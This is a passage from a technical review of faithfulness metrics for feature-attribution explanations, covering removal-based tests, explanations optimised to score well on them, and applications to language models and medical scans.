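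### Cost, tested model and remaining leakage

The table compares the metrics by how much training they need, which model produces the score, and how a selection of features can still reveal the answer.

| Metric | Training needed | Model that produces the score | Remaining leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | New models for every explanation and removal level | New models | Mask shapes, codes, and negative features that survive |
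| Keep and retrain | The same | New models | Mask shapes and codes |
| Keep and fine-tune | Brief training for every explanation and level | Adjusted copies of the original | Mask shapes and codes, with less scope to learn them |
| ROAD | None | The original | No learned codes, but some sensitivity to mask shape |
| EVAL-X | One model | A new model trained on the labels | Features chosen to support a class |
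| In-domain single deletion | One fine-tuning | An adjusted copy of the original | None through the choice of patches |
| F-Fidelity | Fine-tuning | An adjusted copy of the original | Low if the gaps used in training do not depend on the explanation |

The retraining metrics also need explanations for the training images, while ROAD needs them only for the images it tests. With a slow method such as KernelSHAP, computing the training-image explanations can take longer than the training itself.

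ROAD is the only metric in the table that tests the original model unchanged, so it relies on how it fills in the removed pixels to keep the images similar to the model's training data. The other metrics change or replace the model so that inputs with missing features resemble its training data. Developers could avoid choosing between filling in features and changing the model by hiding random features during the original training. They could then test the deployed model itself with features missing.

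## Explanations built to score well on the metrics

If a metric defines a good explanation, one can search for the explanation that scores best on it, and the result shows what the metric rewards. WeightedSHAP searches a short list of weightings, while the methods in this section search over possible rankings of the features. Wickstrøm and colleagues instead started with an existing explanation and adapted the evaluation to favour it.

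In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) say that an explanation solves a metric if no other explanation of the same input scores higher. They ask why anyone who accepts the metric as the measure of quality would use LIME or SHAP instead of the explanation that solves it. Some metrics have known solutions. For example, occlusion always gets a perfect score on a text metric that correlates each word's score with the effect of deleting that word alone, as the single-deletion score does.

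### Searching for the best order of words

Zhou and Shah wanted to solve comprehensiveness and sufficiency together. They average both metrics over every number of words l, from none to all L, and subtract one from the other:

Δ = comprehensiveness − sufficiency = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ v(Tₗ) − v(D∖Tₗ) ], summed over l = 0, …, L.

This is insertion minus deletion, with words deleted from the text. Δ depends only on the ranking, so an input has at most L! different scores. It is also a sum whose terms each depend only on which words are in the top l, so the search can score the start of a ranking before it has placed the remaining words. Beam search uses this as follows:

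1. Try each word in first place and calculate its term of the sum.
2. Keep the B best partial rankings, where B is the beam size.
3. Extend each of them with every word it does not yet contain, add the next term, and again keep the best B.
4. When every word has a place, return the ranking with the highest total.

A search with a larger beam can find features that matter only together. In the earlier example of such a pair, features 2 and 3, a search for the best insertion score with a beam of one keeps feature 1 and ends with a total of 6. A beam of two also keeps feature 2, then adds feature 3 to it and reaches the best total, 7.

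Zhou and Shah tested the search on film-review sentences with an average of 19 words, using a sentiment classifier and a beam of 100.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Δ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
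| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |

Beam search with a beam size of one already reached 0.697 in 0.38 seconds per sentence, while LIME took 4.75 seconds. Hama and colleagues' result implies that no explanation could have scored higher here than exact Shapley values if at most two words interacted at a time and SHAP removed words the same way the metric does. SHAP's lower score must therefore come from interactions among three or more words, error in estimating the Shapley values, or a difference in how SHAP and the metric remove words.

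### Whether the advantage carries over

The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) applies this to explanation scores, arguing that a score validated on one set of systems may not remain valid for later systems built mainly to raise it.

Zhou and Shah therefore scored the same explanations on other metrics. They had to delete 25.2% of the words to change the predicted class when they followed the beam-search ranking, and 28.1% when they followed the ranking from LIME, the next best method. On the metric that occlusion solves, beam search scored 0.438 and LIME 0.527. These checks also delete words and run the same model, so they can't detect an explanation that exploits the deletion itself.

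The search might also pick a word because of an unusual effect it has in one partial sentence. To test this, Zhou and Shah randomly disturbed the rankings. Beam search lost comprehensiveness slightly faster than the other methods but stayed ahead even under heavy disturbance. Its scores also agreed better than those of any other method except LIME with human ratings of how positive or negative each word is, which is reassuring if the classifier relies on positive and negative words.

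In a more independent test, Zhou and Shah randomised the labels of the reviews and then changed the text to match the new labels, so that an accurate model had to rely on the changes. They measured what share of the planted words an explanation ranked at the top. When they added a sentence to reviews of only one class, beam search scored 0.92 and LIME 0.84. When they added sentences to both classes, beam search scored 0.67, behind LIME and occlusion at 0.72. When they replaced common words in both classes, it scored 0.60, behind SHAP at 0.65. The results may be weaker with both classes because deleting a planted sentence does not put the other class's sentence in its place. Beam search was competitive at finding the planted words, but it did not have the clear lead it had on Δ.

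Zhou and Shah recommend using the search, but they point out that, conversely, anyone can turn an explanation method into a metric by scoring other explanations on how close they come to it. LIME, for example, would get the best score on a metric built from LIME. A perfect score therefore means little without a separate reason to accept the metric. Zhou and Shah propose judging explanations by whether they help people with a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation. Their search, like the metrics, deals only with the ranking of the words.

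### What the model does with partial sentences

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, had already searched for explanations that maximise these two metrics. They gave every method the same computing budget, since a search could otherwise score higher simply by running the model more often. On six text datasets, only the method they call Parallel Local Search consistently beat random search. Its largest lead over the next best method was 17 percentage points on comprehensiveness and 5.4 on sufficiency.

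Hase and colleagues also give a reason to distrust such scores on an ordinary model. Suppose a classifier is trained on the sentiment of single words, and an explanation then replaces each word with a marker for a hidden word. The marker did not appear in that training, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on the starting weights and other arbitrary choices. Yet that output enters the score of every word. Hase and colleagues solve this by adding a copy of each training example with most of its words removed at random, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average. They used this training in their search experiments, so the search is less likely to have won by finding inputs the model could not handle.

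*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows how much the scores can depend on partial inputs. It adds a detector to a classifier of film reviews. The detector classifies each input as a whole review, only the words an explanation selected, or the review without those words. Whole reviews go to the original classifier. The combined model outputs full confidence in the predicted class for the selected words and zero confidence for the remaining words. This raised comprehensiveness for attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for whole reviews stayed the same. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 on the combined model, compared with 0.38 for LIME on the original classifier.

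That experiment changed the model while keeping the explanations the same. A search over explanations has to use the model as it is, but it can look for partial inputs on which an ordinary model already behaves strangely.

### Optimised deletion orders for photographs

Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, divided photographs into 49 patches and searched for the best order in which to delete them. They maximised the gap between the scores for removing the least important patches first and removing the most important first, which is again insertion minus deletion. Their method, simulated annealing, starts from a random order and repeatedly swaps two patches. It keeps swaps that improve the score. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps harmful swaps too, but less often as the search goes on.

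Wang and Wang checked how close the search comes to the best possible order by using 16 patches and finding the most damaging set of each size. No deletion curve can fall below the one built from these sets, and the search's curve was almost as low. The exact best order can also be computed, although Wang and Wang regarded this as impractical because 16 patches have about 21 trillion orders. Each point on a curve depends only on which patches are missing, and there are only 65,536 possible sets. The check already requires the model's output for every set, and these outputs are enough to find the best order for removing the patches in each set by extending the best orders for sets with one patch fewer. With 49 patches, there are far too many sets for this.

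The score is the sum of the gap over all the steps. On a ResNet-18, the optimised order scored 31.69, while Grad-CAM, the best of eight existing methods, scored 16.24. The search took about 200 seconds per image, but a simple greedy search reached 27.09 in less than a second. Part of the gain was specific to the output being measured. When Wang and Wang optimised the order for the raw class score and then evaluated it on probabilities, it scored 24.98.

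In one photograph of a snake, the optimised order kept a small bump on the ground until the last few deletions. Wang and Wang suggest that the network may have mistaken the bump for part of the snake. If so, the search found a real error in the model. But the bump may also have mattered only because the rest of the picture had been deleted.

They make four recommendations about how to run a deletion test.

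- *Delete patches, not single pixels.* When they deleted the same area at random, smaller patches made the output fall faster. They attribute this to the images becoming more unfamiliar to the network. With larger patches, the results for zeros and blurring also moved closer together.
- *Remove the least important patches first, or combine both ends.* Removing the most important first also rewards an order that breaks the image quickly, whatever information it removes. With small patches, orders optimised for that end looked the most like noise.
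- *With patches, worry less about the replacement value.* The optimised scores were similar for zeros, mean values and blurring, at 31.69 to 33.84.
- *State whether the curve tracks the probability or the raw class score.* The best orders for the two differ.

The optimised scores only weakly support the advice on replacement values, because the search can find a different order for each replacement and still reach a similar score. The existing methods provide better evidence. On the ResNet-18, the eight methods ranked in the same order with all three replacements, but on AlexNet, an older network, the leading method changed. The advice to remove the least important patches first conflicts with Picard and colleagues' finding that most of the area under the insertion curve comes from unfamiliar images, since insertion and removing the least important patches first both measure the same end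 of the ranking.

### Training a network to rank pixels

Searching separately for every image is slow. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a second network, called AHA, to produce a heat map in one pass, with deletion and insertion as the training objective. Training needs gradients, but an ordinary ranking provides no useful gradient, because a small change in a pixel's score usually leaves the ranking as it was and occasionally makes two pixels swap places abruptly.

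AHA therefore uses a soft ranking during training, which gives each region of the image a share of every rank. Region i's share of rank j depends on −(aᵢ − pⱼ)², where aᵢ is the region's score and the targets pⱼ fall in equal steps from 1. AHA adds random noise to this value, divides the result by a number called the temperature, and rescales until the shares add up to 1 for each region and each rank. The fraction of a region to remove at step k is the sum of its shares of the first k ranks.

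Suppose two regions score 0.9 and 0.4, so the targets are 1 and 0.5. With a temperature of 0.1 and no noise, the first region gets about 92% of first place and the second gets 8%, and the first deletion step removes those shares of each region. A small increase in the first region's score raises its share, and the training procedure can measure how this changes the classifier's output.

Schinagl and colleagues expected a network trained on single pixels to exploit fine patterns that confuse the classifier, so they ranked larger regions, varied the size and position of the grid, and penalised isolated peaks in the heat map.

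AHA had a deletion score of 0.138 and an insertion score of 0.611 in a single pass of 0.016 seconds, using a vision transformer on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. All scores here are averages over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements. The strongest existing method, TIS, runs the transformer on subsets of its patches and had scores of 0.142 and 0.638 in 1.17 seconds. After three further training steps on each image, AHA did better than TIS on both scores, with 0.122 and 0.649 in 0.55 seconds. Each new classifier needs its own explainer, and training one took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards.

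A test with a known answer suggests that the optimisation can find what a model uses. Schinagl and colleagues added a white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and trained the classifier further, until it recognised all the sunglasses photographs with circles. The explainer had not previously processed images with the circle, and at first it highlighted the usual features. As they refined its heat map using the altered classifier, the highlighting moved to the circle. They show this for only one class, but the test does not depend on a deletion score.

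An AHA explainer trained for a different transformer scored 0.650 on insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.715 for the one trained for the transformer being explained. We would expect this order if the explanations were faithful. But the mismatched explainer also beat MDA, an earlier method that optimises the metrics for each image, which scored 0.624 even though it was applied to the correct model. A good part of AHA's score may therefore come from locating the object, which helps with any competent classifier. AHA builds on DINOv3, a large pretrained image network that could supply sharp object outlines regardless of what the classifier relies on.

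### A high score through a different internal pathway

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised the insertion curve and then examined what happened inside the classifier. Their method, EQO, adjusts five nested masks, which keep between 10% and 90% of the photograph, to raise the score of the predicted class. It then averages the masks to rank the pixels.

An image classifier computes its prediction through layers of channels, each of which responds to some feature of the image. A partly masked photograph can produce the same prediction as the original through different channels. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. When it happens, the selected pixels control the output but do not explain how the network classified the original.

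To measure this, they switched off channels in the last feature block one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss most reduced the probability of the predicted class for the original photograph. They stopped when that probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off:

ρ = insertion AUC with the channels off / ordinary insertion AUC.

If ρ is close to 1, the explanation barely depends on the channels that supported the original prediction. Switching off the same number of random channels left the scores almost unchanged, so a low ρ is not just the result of general damage to the network.

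They also ran EQO on a completely black image, targeting each of the 999 classes that the network did not already predict, and counted how often it succeeded. A black image contains no evidence for any of these classes, but the masks mix black with a different replacement colour, so they can form a pattern that is not in the image. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

| Explanation | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ρ | Success on a black image |
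|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 | Not tested |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 | Not tested |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 | 97.1% |
| EQO with strict ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 | 0.1% |
| EQO with looser ClipGrad | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 | 0.1% |

EQO had by far the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. The poor deletion score alone doesn't prove a flaw, because a few pixels can be enough for a prediction even when many others provide the same evidence. The black-image result is much stronger evidence of a problem, because it shows that the method can obtain nearly any class from the masking alone.

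A high ρ could also arise because halving the probability leaves some of the original supporting channels switched on, and these might respond more strongly to the optimised images. Zhang and McMillan tested other stopping points on VGG16. When they continued until the probability had fallen to a quarter, EQO still kept 73% of its insertion score, while the other methods kept between 21% and 28%. This makes rerouting the more likely explanation.

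They also compared the channels' activity on the masked and original images. On VGG16, EQO's mean squared difference was 3.62, compared with 0.57 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. By cosine similarity, which ignores the overall strength of the activity, Integrated Gradients differed from the original even more than EQO did, but its ρ was ordinary. Unusual internal activity alone therefore doesn't establish rerouting.

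The proposed remedy, ClipGrad, restricts the optimisation without changing the classifier. Suppose a unit in the network has an activation of 2 on the original photograph and 3 on the masked one. If the optimiser tries to raise the activation further, strict ClipGrad sets that part of the gradient to zero, but it allows changes that bring the activation back towards 2. The looser version only stops the optimiser from activating units that were inactive on the original. Both versions lost most of EQO's gain in insertion, but still scored above Grad-CAM and had better deletion scores.

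Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that any masking changes a network's internal activity, and that no value of ρ marks where an explanation becomes unfaithful. Their measures can also disagree. With another version of ClipGrad on VGG16, ρ was an ordinary 0.424, but the black-image attack succeeded 95.2% of the time. On a vision transformer, where they masked patches instead of channels, ρ was 0.453 for EQO and 0.467 for an established method. The black-image attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time with EQO, compared with 0.1% for its restricted version.

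### Better explanations or better exploits

For a fixed removal strategy, a ranking with a higher score describes v(S) better in the sense that the metric measures. The disagreement is about whether that v(S) describes the model's use of the original input. One way to test this is to optimise a ranking under one removal strategy and score it under another. Schinagl and colleagues' results allow this comparison on the same 5,000 photographs and the same transformer. The first test inserts pixels into a blurred image and deletes them to black, as MDA's own evaluation does. The second, ROAD, fills in removed pixels from neighbouring ones. Higher scores are better on both tests.

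| Explanation | Insertion minus deletion, blur and black | ROAD, both ends combined |
|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| AHA, one pass | 0.716 | 0.555 |

MDA, which optimises the metrics directly, beats TIS in the first test but loses to it under ROAD. AHA stays ahead of TIS, but its lead shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012. The two tests' scales may not be fully comparable, but the reversal between MDA and TIS does not depend on the scale. This suggests that at least part of MDA's gain was specific to how the first test removed pixels.

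How much freedom the search has probably matters too. Zhou and Shah ranked about 19 words, and Wang and Wang ranked 49 patches, using both ends of the ranking. EQO optimised only insertion, adjusting pixel-level masks over whole images, and produced the clearest exploit. These studies used different models and data, so they do not isolate the cause, but Wang and Wang's optimised heat maps also became noisier as the patches became smaller.

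The planted words and the white circle show that optimisation can recover what a model uses, but the black images show that it can also produce a prediction from the masks. Zhang and McMillan suggest that more realistic replacements, including ROAD's, might limit rerouting, but they tested only solid colours and blur. Hase and colleagues trained their text models on inputs with parts missing. Running EQO on an image classifier trained in a similar way, with missing pixels, would show how much of the rerouting occurs because the network wasn't trained on masked images.

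## Tests on language models and medical scans

An evaluator who removes a patch from a photograph has to fill the gap with something. With text, the evaluator can also close the gap, but this changes the sentence in other ways. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by an embedding (a vector of numbers) and uses the token's position in the sequence. The table shows the effect of removing "is" from "This movie is great", an example from *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024).

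| Removal rule | Length and positions | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | Shorter, and later tokens move forward | "This movie great", which is ungrammatical |
| Replace it with a mask, unknown-word or padding token | Unchanged | A marker that rarely or never occurs in ordinary text |
| Set its embedding to zero | Unchanged | A vector that stands for no word |
| Block attention to it | Unchanged | No information from "is" reaches the other tokens |
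| Substitute a likely word | Usually unchanged | A fluent sentence, possibly the original one |

Many implementations replace a token with another instead of removing it, to keep the input's length stable, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), for example, replaces whole sentences of a prompt with end-of-sequence tokens.

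Hase and colleagues compared these rules on BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, and its relative RoBERTa. They removed random tokens and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least with mask tokens and blocked attention. For BERT on film reviews, zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens did. Averaging over likely substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule, although it produces the most natural text. With up to 80% of the words missing, the substitutes may have formed a different sentence with its own sentiment.

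BERT tolerates mask tokens, as expected of a model that saw many of them in training. Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they learn to predict each token from the ones before it, and they normally never see a mask token in training. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* tested how masking and other alterations affect Gemma-2b, a small decoder-only model. It counted an altered film review as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. For the version trained to follow instructions, 93% to 99% of the texts with mask tokens were out-of-distribution, depending on which attribution method chose the words to alter. The figures were 20% to 81% for deletion, 63% to 81% for blocked attention, and 1% to 11% for text rewritten by another language model. These results cast doubt on the claim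 in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) that mask tokens remove a word's meaning without out-of-distribution artefacts.

For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the reviews, by contrast, almost none of the altered texts counted as out-of-distribution, and the rankings of attribution methods agreed whichever removal rule the test used. The agreement between rankings suggests that fine-tuning made the choice of rule matter less. The low counts alone are weak evidence of this, because fine-tuning can also make a model worse at estimating which text is likely.

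### The matching bias in text

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) proposed scoring a word by replacing it with BERT's likely substitutes and averaging the outputs, which approximates conditional removal. In the paper's deletion test, this beat methods that replaced the word with zeros or an unknown-word token. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, pointed out that the test also used BERT to replace words. They repeated the test, added a method that deletes the word, and ran a second test that deletes words instead of replacing them. Lower scores are better.

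| Data | How the test removes words | Method using BERT substitutes | Method deleting the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews | BERT substitutes | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs | Deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs | BERT substitutes | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scores better when the test removes words the same way the method does. The zeros and surrogate explanations showed the same pattern on handwritten digits. When Pham and colleagues instead retrained the classifier on the altered reviews, the method that deletes words did significantly better in one of six comparisons, and the other five showed no significant difference.

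Pham and colleagues also found a weakness in the BERT method that deletion scores do not detect. In a review that calls a film a "good stepping stone" for its director, BERT predicts the missing word "stepping" with a probability of 0.98. The method therefore nearly always replaces the word with itself and gives it an importance score near zero, even after they randomised the weights of the classifier's final layer. The inpainting model that put the snow back behind the husky caused the same problem in photographs.

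### Controlling how many words remain

Removing whole words is a drastic change, so some recent metrics remove them at random, with probabilities taken from the attribution. Two of these, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, respectively. Both scale each token's score to lie between 0 and 1. Soft-NS keeps the token's embedding with that probability and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft-NC sets the embedding to zero with that probability, so high-scoring tokens are the most likely to be removed.

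*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) showed that explanations do better on these metrics when they give words higher scores, regardless of which words get them. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while a method called Value Zeroing kept 8. The random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for the best of six established methods, so Soft-NS can't be measuring faithfulness. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) nevertheless reports the uncorrected metrics, alongside ordinary deletion curves.

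Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected number of words:

1. Choose a target share π of the tokens.
2. Raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals π.
3. Zero embeddings at random according to the new scores, and measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token move.
4. Average over 15 random draws, repeat for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, and take the area under the curve.

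Suppose one method scores the two words of a text 0.81 and 0.09, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.3. The first keeps 0.9 words on average and the second keeps 1.2. For a target mean score of 0.6, raising the first method's scores to the power α = 1/2 turns them into 0.9 and 0.3. The two methods then get the same result, as they should if their scores differed only in overall level.

The movement in step 3 is the Hellinger distance H between the two sets of probabilities, compared with the distance H₀ after zeroing every token:

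π-Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H) / H₀, with high-scoring tokens kept,

π-Soft-NC = H / H₀, with high-scoring tokens removed.

Higher values are better for both metrics. Ordinary deletion and insertion curves do not need this correction, because every ranking removes the same number of tokens at each step. Unlike those curves, the new metrics also depend on how widely the scores are spread.

Huang and Chan compared their method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention weights, with seven existing methods and random scores. They used the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. They also ran deletion and insertion on the classification datasets, recording how often the predicted label changed, so more changes are better for deletion and fewer for insertion. The table gives averages for Llama. Its third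 column leaves out BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

| Explanation | π-Soft-NS (higher is better) | π-Soft-NC (higher is better) | π-Soft-NC without BoolQ | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.502 | 0.231 | 0.213 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.567 | 0.276 | 0.152 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.552 | 0.266 | 0.142 |
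| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.568 | 0.286 | 0.150 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.550 | 0.269 | 0.175 |

Grad-ELLM scores best on π-Soft-NC, while Value Zeroing scores best on deletion but below random on π-Soft-NC. Huang and Chan attribute Grad-ELLM's weaker insertion score to its dense heat maps, in which small errors easily change how the words are ranked. Much of the disagreement between deletion and π-Soft-NC comes from BoolQ. Grad-ELLM's π-Soft-NC there was 2.398, so removing some of the tokens moved the output more than twice as far as zeroing all of them. Such values look more like a reaction to damaged input than a loss of evidence, and they dominate the average. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing and attention lead on π-Soft-NC, as they do on deletion.

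There are other reasons for caution about Grad-ELLM's lead. Huang and Chan chose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model by comparing scores on the same metrics. On Mistral, the average π-Soft-NC scores ranged only from 0.490 to 0.520, and random importance scores averaged 0.499. When Huang and Chan froze Llama's attention weights at their values for the full text, so that removals could not change them, Value Zeroing came first and Grad-ELLM fell behind most of the other methods. The correction removes a real bias but does not establish which method is most faithful.

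Value Zeroing scores a token by zeroing its representation inside the model and measuring the effect. It therefore has the usual advantage of a method that removes features the same way the metric does. Huang and Chan remark that it should in theory be the upper bound for deletion and insertion if the test tracks the prediction's probability. That is too strong, because scores from removing one feature at a time can miss a pair of words when either is enough for the prediction. Huang and Chan expect the advantage to be weaker when the test counts label changes, as theirs did, but Value Zeroing still came first on deletion for Llama and second for Mistral.

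### Answers about images

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in free text, so there may be no class probability to track. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, use the perplexity of a fixed correct answer instead:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens, image) ), summed over the T tokens of the answer.

If the model gives each token of the answer a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If replacing the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour lowers those probabilities to 1/4, the perplexity rises to 4, so the ratio to the original is 2. The score is the area under the curve of this ratio as the share of replaced pixels goes from 0 to 90%. (The paper's main text has an extra exponential in the ratio, but its appendix gives the version described here.) A high area is better when the most important pixels are replaced first, and a low area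 is better when the least important are replaced first.

Bousselham and colleagues keep the answer fixed because newly generated text is hard to grade. A model that first recognises a coucal may answer "a bird" once part of the picture is gone, which is true but less precise. However, the metric may then track an answer the model would not have given.

With a fixed answer, it is easy to tell when the image hardly matters, because an answer whose perplexity never changes has an area of 0.9. On a set of questions about photographs, all eight explanations of LLaVA-1.5 scored between 0.88 and 0.93 when the most important pixels were removed first. The model could probably predict many of the answers from the question alone, in which case no ranking of pixels could do well.

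On ImageNet photographs, the scores for another model, BakLLaVA, ranged from 6.13 to 18.10, and the paper's own method, DEX-AR, scored highest. Integrated Gradients came second with 13.50, but it scored 12.77 when the pixels it ranked least important were removed first, so its ranking hardly separated useful pixels from useless ones. Like the loss on the handwritten digits, perplexity has no upper limit, so a few images can dominate the average.

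*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) ranks image and question tokens together. Its test removes image tokens by altering pixels and question tokens by replacing them with padding tokens. If padding disturbs the model more than altered pixels do, a word can rank above an image region that holds more of the evidence.

### Breast scans with four kinds of removal

A heat map that highlights a lesion can persuade a doctor even if the model relied on something else. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested heat maps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The model treats each scan as a stack of slices and divides each slice into patches. It classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly.

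Poolpol and colleagues note that patch size, the replacement for deleted patches, and the choice between the predicted and the true class can all affect such a test. Of these, they varied only the replacement. They filled patches with "black" or "white" values far outside the range of the scans, filled them with the darkest value in the scan, or used attention masking, which leaves the patches out of the transformer's calculations. The table shows deletion scores for some of the methods, where lower is better.

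| Explanation | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the test barely separates any method from a random ranking. All the scores are close to one third, about what we would expect if a three-class model's output no longer depended on the scan. With attention masking, the best methods beat the random ranking by 0.176.

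In the tests by Poolpol and colleagues, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM lead under all four replacement rules, and the differences between the two are well within the margins of error. The replacement mainly changed how clearly the test separated good methods from bad ones. This is a weaker effect than they conclude, which is that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. They also write that methods perform much like random removal under fixed-intensity replacement, which is true of black replacement but not of white.

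Grad-CAM explains one class, whereas a map of attention weights is the same for every class. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues also averaged the class-specific maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, while the plain attention map scored 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore seems to come from explaining a specific class. However, the averaged maps also used absolute gradients, so part of the change may come from losing the gradients' signs.

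They recommend using attention masking for transformers, comparing class-specific methods separately from the others, and testing heat maps quantitatively before interpreting them clinically. They correctly note that faithfulness does not depend on the model's accuracy. However, the results come from one model and one task, and when a model is uncertain, its confidence has less room to fall, so methods can differ less in their scores.

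### Better overlap with tumours, without a clear gain in faithfulness

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, changed the model's training instead of the test. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They then trained a second version with an extra reward for Grad-CAM heat maps that flipped or cropped in the same way as the scan. The training used no tumour outlines, so any improvement in the maps' overlap with the tumours was a by-product.

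| Measure | Ordinary training | Training for consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Maps whose highest point is inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's total score inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion AUC (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region-by-region removal, IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Overlap and insertion improved, but deletion got worse and the third removal metric stayed the same. For meningiomas, one of the three tumour types, deletion improved (0.41 instead of 0.69) and insertion got worse (0.90 instead of 0.96). Akter and colleagues conclude that overlap and faithfulness need separate measurements.

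The areas under the deletion and insertion curves rose by the same amount, so insertion minus deletion is 0.37 for both models. The second model's confidence may stay higher on partial scans whichever pixels remain, which would raise both curves without any improvement in the ranking. Comparing each model's heat maps with random rankings for that model would test this. Scores from two models are harder to compare than scores for two explanations of one model, because the curves also depend on the model.

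Greater overlap with the tumour might not be desirable here, because a faithful map should highlight the tumour's surroundings if the models rely on them. Earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. For pituitary tumours, both models were more than 94% accurate, but the highest point of the map lay inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases.

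### What carries over from photographs

The matching bias carries over most clearly. In tests on text, Pham and colleagues reversed the ranking of two methods by changing only how the test removed words. The advantage of leaving patches out of a transformer's input also carries over, at least to one model of breast scans. In both photographs and scans, blacking out patches hid differences between explanations that appeared when the transformer skipped the patches instead.

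Rankings were more stable in the breast study than on ImageNet. Changing the filling moved Integrated Gradients from first to last on ImageNet, but the same two methods led throughout the breast study. That study tried all four removal rules only on gradient-based explanations, and three of the rules filled patches with a single value, so its rankings were less likely to change.

A replacement for removed features that suits one model may not suit another, even when both take the same kind of data. A mask token suits BERT but not the instruction-following Gemma, and "black" in the breast study was far darker than anything in a real scan, whereas the background of a handwritten digit is already black. An evaluator who moves to a new model can check a replacement with little computation by removing features at random and comparing the scores with those of real explanations, as Poolpol and colleagues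 did.

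## How far the metrics agree, and what justifies choosing one

Many of the studies so far scored the same explanations on two metrics and found that a different one came out best on each. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) measured this disagreement directly, using methods from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. A good psychological test is valid, meaning it measures what it should, and reliable, meaning its results are consistent. Without correct explanations to compare with, they could check only reliability, but a metric that is unreliable cannot be valid either.

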